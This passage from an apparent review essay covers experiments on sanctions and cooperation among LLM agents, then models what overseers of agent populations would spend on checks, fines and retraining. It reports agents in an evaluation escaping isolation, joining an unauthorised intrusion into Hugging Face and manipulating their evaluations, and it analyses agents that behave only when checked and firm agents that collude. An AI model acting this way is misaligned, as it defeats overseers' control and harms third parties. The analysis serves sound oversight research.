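The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. The four conventional models reached and sustained high contributions. Groups of o1-mini agents left the sanctioning community, and their contributions fell to zero. With low or medium reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened. With high effort, it swung between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview.

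Free-riding was common in three of the five reasoning configurations, but two of those results come from a single run each. The other models had five runs each. One run with o1-preview cost about $55, compared with $0.28 for Llama.

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. They used 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, while the models used between 0 and 0.88. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say the models strongly prefer rewards, although 0.88 is close to an even split.

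Average earnings show how much agents lost to punishment. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Average earnings should therefore equal 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, minus the losses from punishment. By this calculation, GPT-4o agents lost almost nothing and Llama agents lost about 4 tokens each per round. GPT-4o earned more than any other model, although Llama contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o did. With high effort, o3-mini lost more than 10 tokens per agent per round and earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

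### Punishment that lowers contributions

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested peer punishment on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of the same contribution game as Fehr and Gächter's students. In the version with punishment, an agent could pay one token to take three from another. The table gives average contributions in the last round.

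| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |

Punishment raised contributions by about 12 tokens among people and lowered them slightly in every model. One reason may be that the models often fined the wrong agents. In the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models, agents who contributed more received more punishment, while the 32B model mostly punished low contributors. Some people also punish cooperators, apparently out of revenge, but the models showed almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing in the next. The 1.5B and 14B models already punished high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

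Teo's study is a working draft by an independent researcher, and it treats the pattern of targeting as unsettled. It probably understates how much the agents punished, because the program counted any unreadable answer as zero punishment. The models are small by current standards, and the change of direction at 32B suggests that larger ones may behave differently.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, also let agents punish each other. Ten agents fish from a shared lake for up to 50 rounds. Each decides how hard to fish and whether to punish someone, then proposes a rule for the community and votes on the proposals. A run ends early if the fish stock collapses or an agent starves. The parameter list sets the penalty at 10 and the punisher's cost at 0. If the language-model runs used those values, punishers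 gave up nothing, so the second-order free-rider problem could not arise.

Gupta and colleagues first ran the game with simple programmed agents. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation soon collapsed. They did not repeat that test with the language models, so their experiment does not show how much punishment helped those agents.

Survival time differed greatly between models. With a fast-growing stock, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, compared with only 2% for whether the agents started with altruistic or selfish instructions.

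### Whether agents copy those who earn more

The cost formulas in earlier sections assume that agents copy others who earn more, and that the selection intensity β affects how reliably they do so. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) builds this assumption into an experiment that recreates a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. In that model, punishers can sustain cooperation if they also punish those who fail to punish. Eight agents running Llama-3-70B dined in groups of four and split the bill, so ordering the expensive meal counted as defection.

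The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies. Some agents always cooperated and never punished, others cooperated and punished defectors, and "moralists" cooperated and punished both defectors and non-punishers. "Reluctant cooperators" defected until someone punished them, then cooperated from then on. After each of ten rounds, the Fermi rule with β = 1 determined whether an agent adopted another's strategy.

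The six runs combined each of two starting mixtures with each of three settings for the cost of punishment. When a punishment cost the target three or six times as much as the punisher, moralists and other punishers replaced the reluctant cooperators in all four runs. When the language model chose the costs, the reluctant cooperators took over in both runs.

These results support the theory only weakly, because the model just carried out its assigned strategy, which it did without error, and a formula determined who copied whom. Luck also played a part in which type of punisher won, because moralists and ordinary punishers earn the same once nobody defects, and with eight agents one type can disappear within a few rounds.

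Teo's agents were free to choose, and they did not behave as if they were copying higher earners. In a public goods game without sanctions, the member who contributes least always earns most, so copying the top earner would push contributions down. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data that Teo uses, but rose by 0.13 to 0.24 among the Qwen models. However, the prompts showed each agent only its own earnings and the others' contributions, so an agent would have had to work out who earned most.

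For each extra token it expected the others to give, the 32B model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5B model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more. If agents follow others' contributions instead of earnings, how fast an incentive spreads cooperation depends on how strongly they respond to those contributions, which the cost models leave out.

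In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, agents could see how successful their peers were, decide whether to copy them, and vote on a community rule. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B with both the information about peers and the vote, with only one of them, and with neither. Groups survived 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with only the information about peers and 27.1 with only the vote. The degrees of freedom in the paper's statistical tests imply that its comparison figure of 21.0 is the average of all four versions, which would put the version with both at about 23. Information about peers helped little by itself and may have shortened survival when combined with voting. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied peers who had done well only in the short term.

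In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, everyone's earnings were visible. The researchers had GPT-4o classify the reasons that agents gave for their decisions. Agents mentioned maximising their payoff in about 94% of their explanations for choosing a community, whether their model cooperated or increasingly defected. These stated reasons may not be what caused the decisions. None of these studies reports what share of agents' strategy switches were to a better-paid strategy, which was 71% for the Vienna students.

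Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the payoffs, with one run for each change. Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its tokens in every version. Raising the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.6 and then 2.5 cuts the net cost of contributing a token in a group of seven from 0.83 to 0.77 and then 0.64, but o1-mini's average contribution rose from 4.0 to 5.4 and then fell to 1.4. Single runs cannot establish a pattern, but neither model reacted to the payoff gap as the cost formulas require. An institution would have gained little by paying Llama to cooperate in this game, because Llama already contributed most of its tokens.

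### A central authority

The institution in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the outside institution in the cost models. The agents run two competing firms that choose how much of several goods to produce, and prices fall as output rises. Earlier work had found that language models running such firms divide the market between them, so that each firm specialises and both earn more at their customers' expense. The institution in this experiment is meant to prevent cooperation between the agents rather than sustain it.

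The researchers compared three regimes, with 90 runs each across six pairings of models. The first had no rules, and the second had a written ban on collusion in the prompt. In the third, a public document listed the violations, the sanctions and the ways to regain good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, and another applied the listed sanctions and logged them.

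Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with enforced sanctions, and the average score on the researchers' collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban made no reliable difference. The agents facing sanctions were also told in detail what the authority was watching for, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this information from that of the sanctions.

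These sanctions also had an easier task than those in a public goods game. A firm that breaks a collusive arrangement gains at once by producing more, so its short-term interest matches the authority's goal. In a public goods game, sanctions must work against players' short-term interest in every round. The headline results report the level of collusion under each regime but not the cost of enforcement, so they cannot test the predictions about budgets.

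A public goods experiment could resemble the cost models more closely. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to a public goods game and varies how much of the punishment the agents can see.

### Cooperation without sanctions

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests four other ways to sustain cooperation, none of which involves an authority that rewards or fines. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other dilemmas. Every combination of models played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

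When the games had only one round and no extra mechanism, the five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases. But the prompts told every agent to maximise its own points, which makes defecting the right answer in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The result therefore shows that the models can follow the instruction, but not how they would behave without it.

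The mechanisms change what a selfish player should do. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. With reputation, they meet new partners and see those partners' past behaviour. With mediation, players can let a third party decide for them, for example one that cooperates only if every player has delegated to it. With contracts, they agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

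In the table, 0% means that everyone earned what they would if all defected, and 100% means that everyone earned what they would if all cooperated. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues use the replicator equation to calculate what happens if users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
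| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | almost 100% |

Selection in this calculation acts on the choice of model, and the agents do not copy each other. Without a mechanism, selection removes models that cooperate unconditionally, and with one, it removes models that defect.

Contracts are the mechanism most like a sanction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 1.5, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. Because this fine goes to the partner, it needs no budget for payments and doesn't reduce the pair's total payoff. Someone still has to enforce it, though CoopEval treats enforcement as free. Contracts could also be lopsided. In the equal mix,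 Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude earned 56%.

### Wording, memory and play money

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the sanctions. Teo called the same punishment a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or "punishment". Last-round contributions in the 14B model ranged from 5.9 tokens with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment", while punishment itself made a difference of only 2.2 tokens in that model. With "fee", the 7B model contributed 16.0, slightly more than without any punishment. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanctions lowers contributions and the word does not. His figures show no consistent order among the words, but they also show that one wording is not enough to measure the effect of a fine.

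Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story about a community project, again with one run per model. Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%, while Llama hardly changed. GPT-4o never free-rode in their sanctioning experiment but free-rode in most of CoopEval's one-round public goods games. The two experiments differed in model version, instructions, number of rounds and availability of sanctions, so it is impossible to say which caused the change.

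The models were probably also trained on text about these games. Teo found that the 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts. But when the prompt announced the final round, where theory predicts defection, the model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the settings tested. He infers that it recalls a typical response to a kind of game instead of working out what to do in this one. Gupta and colleagues hid the exact link between actions and payoffs for a similar reason. If a model recognises the game, its response to a textbook fine may be a poor predictor of its response to a sanction in a real task.

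The groups are also small. In the finite-population model, the margin by which an incentive must exceed the payoff gap to reach a given level of cooperation is proportional to 1/(N − 1), so it is about eight times as large for seven agents as for 50. Even if agents imitated as the model assumes, an incentive that worked in one of these groups could not be applied unchanged to a larger population. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, all the agents in a group were also copies of one model, whereas CoopEval shows how differently models can fare when they interact with each other.

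Finally, the tokens have no value outside the prompt. Laboratory participants take home real money, but an agent responds to its earnings only as far as its instructions and training lead it to. A researcher can strengthen this response by adding a sentence that tells the agent to maximise its payoffs, as CoopEval does. The researcher therefore partly chooses the selection intensity β, and an estimate from one prompt may not hold for another.

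## What an overseer of AI agents would have to spend

The cost formulas assume that agents copy whatever behaviour earns more. The experiments give little sign that language models do this on their own, but behaviour that earns more can still spread because people and training processes decide which agents keep running. An overseer, meaning the company, platform or public body responsible for a population of agents, has to know how behaviour spreads before it can set a budget.

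### How behaviour spreads among agents

Operators, the people or firms that run agents, may replace one model or set of instructions with another that does better. They would choose based on their own profit, so a fine affects the choice only if the operator has to pay it.

Agents may also adopt tactics that worked for other agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and divided up tasks, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They wanted information about how the evaluation worked, so a monetary fine might not have deterred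 them.

Finally, a developer may train a model on transcripts of its successful runs. The payoff is then whatever score the developer uses to pick the transcripts. If that score counts only finished tasks, a fine of any size recorded in a separate account has no effect. For the fine to matter, the developer would have to subtract it from the score.

The quantities in the models then have the following counterparts.

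| Quantity | Among AI agents | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff gap (d) | What an agent or its operator gains by, say, skipping a required test or overusing a shared tool | Run the same tasks with the shortcut open and closed |
| Selection intensity (β) | How reliably operators or training pick the option that earns more | Log each choice with the earnings of both options |
| Mutation rate (μ) | Model updates, edited prompts and errors that change behaviour regardless of payoff | Count changes while both behaviours earn the same |
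| Population size (N) | The number of agents that change independently | Test how often agents change together |
| Detection (q) | The chance that a check exposes a defector | Plant known violations and count how many the checks find |

An overseer with test copies of its agents could measure the gap and the mutation rate fairly directly. Estimating selection intensity, β, requires records of real choices. If operators picked the option that earned $1 a day more in 73% of cases, β would be about 1 per dollar. The overseer could plant violations to measure its detection rate, but only for the kinds of violation it has thought of.

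### A worked budget

The figures in this example are invented. An overseer has 10,000 agents, each of which could gain $1 a day by defecting. Each day, 1% of cooperating agents start defecting. The overseer checks every agent daily at $0.10 each and uses an incentive of $2 a day. Changing a payoff by $1 costs the overseer $1, as in the models with an efficiency of 1.

The speed of copying also matters. Suppose β is 1 per dollar and each agent, or its operator, compares results with another a little more than twice a day. Under the Fermi rule, a defector who earns $1 a day less than cooperators switches to cooperating after about one day. The upkeep formula, μ/(θ − d), gives a defector share of 1%, or 100 agents.

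Penalizing these 100 agents costs $2 each, or $200 a day. Rewarding the 9,900 cooperators costs $2 each, or $19,800 a day. Checks cost $1,000 a day either way, so an overseer that uses penalties spends $1,200 a day, five sixths of it on checks. If operators paid the fines out of a deposit, the overseer could make money on the fines, and checks would be its only real expense.

The table changes one assumption at a time, with rounded results.

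| Change | Defectors | Penalties per day | Rewards per day | Checks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $200 | $19,800 | $1,000 |
| Gap of $5, incentive of $10 | 47 | $470 | $99,500 | $1,000 |
| Gap of $1.90, incentive still $2 | 930 | $1,900 | $18,100 | $1,000 |
| Gap of $2.10, incentive still $2 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% lapse per day | 10 | $20 | $19,980 | $1,000 |
| 5% lapse per day | 500 | $1,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 |
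| One comparison a week | 1,500 | $3,000 | $17,000 | $1,000 |
| One comparison a month | 6,500 | $13,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Checks on one agent in ten, incentives ten times as large | 100 | $200 | $19,800 | $100 |

The payoff gap largely determines the cost of rewards. With penalties, the danger is underestimating the gap. If it is actually $2.10, everyone eventually defects and the overseer pays $20,000 a day for fines that change nothing. At the original gap of $1, raising the fine to $4 would still cost only about $200 a day, so setting the fine too high is cheaper than measuring the gap precisely, as long as checks rarely flag innocent agents.

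The most important factor is how fast agents lapse relative to how fast copying corrects them. Operators are unlikely to reconsider their choice of model twice a day. If they do so once a month and 1% of agents lapse every day, even an unlimited fine leaves 30% of the population defecting. The overseer would need a way to correct agents that doesn't depend on anyone copying a neighbour with a higher payoff.

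How detection affects the budget depends mainly on how large a fine the overseer can impose. Becker's rule of fewer inspections and larger fines saves the overseer $900 a day in the last row of the table. But if the largest possible fine is $5, the overseer must check 40% of agents daily, at a cost of $400. If the checks also miss half the defectors, it must check 80%, for $800. If the largest possible fine is then only $2, even checking every agent daily will not work, because the average loss of $1 only cancels the gain from defecting.

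Mistakes could cost more than any of this. If the checks wrongly flag 1% of cooperators and a person reviews every flag for $20, reviewing the 100 defectors and 99 wrongly flagged cooperators would cost almost $4,000 a day, four times as much as the automatic checks.

### Who pays the fine

An operator can delete a fined agent and start an identical one under a new name, whereas a human offender cannot easily change identity. Törnberg notes that agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured, which weakens reputations and makes sanctions harder to enforce. He concludes that accountability must rest on identifiable human or organisational operators, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran.

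One way to do this is to require a deposit. With a fine of $20 per agent, operators would deposit $200,000 for the whole population. At 5% interest, this would cost them about $27 a day, which is small compared with the cost of the checks.

Törnberg also suggests a way to fund checking, using scientific publishing by AI agents as an example. Operators would earn credits by reviewing others' work and spend them when they submit their own. In the worked budget, each agent could check one other agent a day, which would move the $1,000 from the overseer to the operators. Törnberg warns that such credits can encourage superficial reviews and collusion, so the reviews also need checking. He also recommends reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, since agents running the same model may make the same errors.

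### Copies that change together

Shared models also reduce the effective population size. In the formula for the smallest sufficient incentive, N is the number of agents that change one at a time, but agents that share a model may change together. Statisticians make a similar correction when survey respondents resemble each other. N agents whose behaviour has correlation r are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 agents are equivalent to about ten.

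If five operators run 2,000 agents each, and all of an operator's agents change strategy together, the incentive must exceed the payoff gap by $1.15 to reach 99% cooperation at β = 1, up from about a twentieth of a cent. The $2 incentive that was ample for 10,000 independent agents falls slightly short.

When agents lapse together, the average cost of fines may stay the same, but the daily cost becomes less predictable. If each agent lapses independently for a day at a time, the overseer fines about 100 agents every day. If each operator's agents lapse together 1% of the time, the overseer fines nobody on about 19 days out of 20, and on the other day usually fines 2,000 agents at a cost of $4,000. If all 10,000 agents run on one model and a change to it makes them all stop cooperating at once, no cooperators remain to copy, so incentives that work through imitation have no effect.

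Similar behaviour also makes monitoring cheaper. If 1% of an operator's agents break a rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling 300 agents from each of the five operators would cost $150 a day instead of $1,000. The overseer would not identify every offender, but it could charge each operator for the estimated number. This works if the operator can correct its agents. It also removes the incentive to restart a fined agent under a new name.

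### Agents that behave only when checked

Agents may also learn to recognise checks. Suppose one agent in 10,000 cooperates when the overseer is checking and defects otherwise. It never pays a fine, so it earns $1 a day more than an honest cooperator. At the copying speed in the worked budget, agents like it would make up half the population in about nine days. The overseer would see fines fall, as they do when cooperation succeeds.

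According to Törnberg, the agents in the July incident organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, so this risk is not purely theoretical. An overseer could test for the problem by comparing how agents behave in obvious checks and in checks they cannot distinguish from ordinary work. Only the hidden checks deter an agent that can recognise the obvious ones. If an overseer can hide only 5% of its daily checks, the fine has to exceed $20 to make evasion unprofitable, however much it spends on the other 95%.

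### Replacing or retraining agents

An overseer of AI agents can also do what a government cannot do to citizens, which is to shut down a defector and start a fresh copy of a cooperative agent. In the worked budget, about 100 agents lapse each day and the fines cost about $2 per lapse, so replacement is cheaper if it costs less than $2. If operators compare results only once a week, each lapse costs about $36 in fines, because a defector keeps defecting for much longer. Replacement would then be cheaper at almost any plausible price, and it would hold defection to about 1% instead of 15%.

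Retraining changes the whole population at once. Suppose it costs $50,000 and lowers the daily lapse rate from 1% to 0.1%. Under penalties, it would save $180 a day and pay for itself in about nine months. With weekly comparisons, it would save about $2,700 a day and pay for itself in under three weeks. If retraining made agents cooperate without rewards, an overseer that had been paying $19,800 a day in rewards would recover the cost in three days. Permanent rewards therefore make little sense unless the overseer does not control the agents and so cannot retrain them.

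With either method, the overseer still needs checks to find out which agents to replace or retrain. Both methods can also favour evasion. An overseer that replaces every defector it catches with copies of agents that passed selects for agents that pass checks. If some of those agents are the evaders described above, replacement spreads them faster than imitation would.

### Incentives for the developers

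The overseer may also need to influence the companies that build the agents. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer works at a higher speed s, but if it wins, it has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

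Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones if s(1 − p) is above 1. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one. Against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it wins on average three times the share of the prize that a safe developer would, and wins it sooner. Unsafe work therefore spreads if 3s(1 − p) is above 1. For a speed of s = 1.5, this gives three cases.

| Risk of disaster | Better for the developers | What spreads |
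|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Only the middle case needs an incentive. In this model, safe developers provide it themselves, by slowing an unsafe rival or speeding up a safe one, and either action reduces their own speed. Sanctions can thus slow safe work as well as unsafe work. They can still help when the punisher loses as much speed as the target. The paper contrasts this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment has to be highly cost-efficient. Rewards need to add more speed than the rewarder gives up. If a developer gives up 1.5 in speed to add 3 to a safe rival's, the risk above which developers who give rewards do better than unsafe ones falls from 78% to 44%. Rewarding helps safe work to spread but remains rare, because safe developers who give no rewards do better still.

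When the risk is below 33%, very effective sanctions suppress fast work that would leave everyone better off in the model. Rewards don't have this effect, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high.

The case against strict sanctions is much weaker for systems that can harm the public, because the model assumes that a disaster hurts only the unsafe developer. If outsiders also lose an amount H, and the prize is worth B, unsafe work is better overall only when the risk of disaster is below (1 − 1/s)/(1 + H/B). At a speed of s = 1.5, that limit is 33% if outsiders lose nothing, 17% if they lose as much as the prize is worth, and 3% if they lose ten times as much.

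Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only broken promises. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) report that voluntary commitments, enforced by peers or an institution, led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario they considered.

### Regulators and users

In the race model, someone always carries out the sanctions. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, developers choose whether to be safe, and users choose whether to adopt the product. Enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing, so they stop enforcing the rules, however large the fine for unsafe developers.

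Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch can produce cycles. In one example, safety costs 0.5, the fine is 1.5, enforcement costs 0.5 and a catch earns the regulator a net 1.5. If all users adopt, developers prefer safety when more than a third of regulators enforce, and regulators prefer to enforce when fewer than two thirds of developers are safe. Behaviour cycles around these two thresholds. A larger fine lowers the share of regulators who enforce at the centre of the cycle but leaves the share of safe developers there at two thirds, which is the paradox of penalties again.

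Users can break the cycle if they know which regulators do their job. When they adopt only products that a reliable regulator oversees, careless regulators lose their funding, which depends on adoption. In the simulations, this produced safe products and full adoption when enforcement cost 0.5 and the funding was worth 4, but not when enforcement cost 5.

In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users instead check developers themselves, at a cost, over ten rounds. A developer earns 4 per round from a user, safety costs 0.5, and the fine for being unsafe is 0.1. With a user who never checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. With a user who checks and leaves after the first violation, the unsafe developer averages 0.39 a round. By these figures, a developer earns more by being safe if more than about 11% of adopters check.

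In the simulations, developers made safe products when checking cost little, even though the fine was small. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles because users stopped checking once developers seemed safe. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and adoption collapsed. Full trust was stable only if the fine exceeded the cost of safety. Bashir and colleagues conclude that policymakers should keep the cost of monitoring low. An overseer could do this by publishing its results, and customers who then left an unsafe operator would penalize it at no cost to the overseer.

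The press could provide such information too. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), which models self-interested developers and users, finds that media coverage can encourage developers to make safe products because they risk losing their reputation. Coverage fails to do this when the information is unreliable, or when accessing it or making products safe costs too much.

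### Institutions for groups of agents

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues apply these questions to AI agents in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper they presented in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents increasingly share codebases, databases and computing power, which they describe as artificial commons, open to the same overuse and free-riding as a fishery. Agents that behave well individually can still produce a bad collective result, so they propose testing a model together with the rules it works under.

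The paper proposes evaluations that vary the model, the task, the shared resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways to recover after a sanction. These would supply several of the numbers an overseer needs, because the payoff gap and the response to a fine probably differ between settings. The paper does not show which institutions work.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call for sanctions that agents can interpret and that are legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than for more punishment. Meeting these conditions raises the overseer's costs. Checking one agent in ten saved $900 a day in the worked budget, but only because the fine rose to twenty times what the offender had gained. Keeping the fine at $2 requires checking every agent, with checks that rarely miss. Reversing a mistaken sanction requires a record of each case and someone to hear appeals, which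 adds to the cost of review. To reverse a deletion, the overseer also has to keep a copy of the agent.
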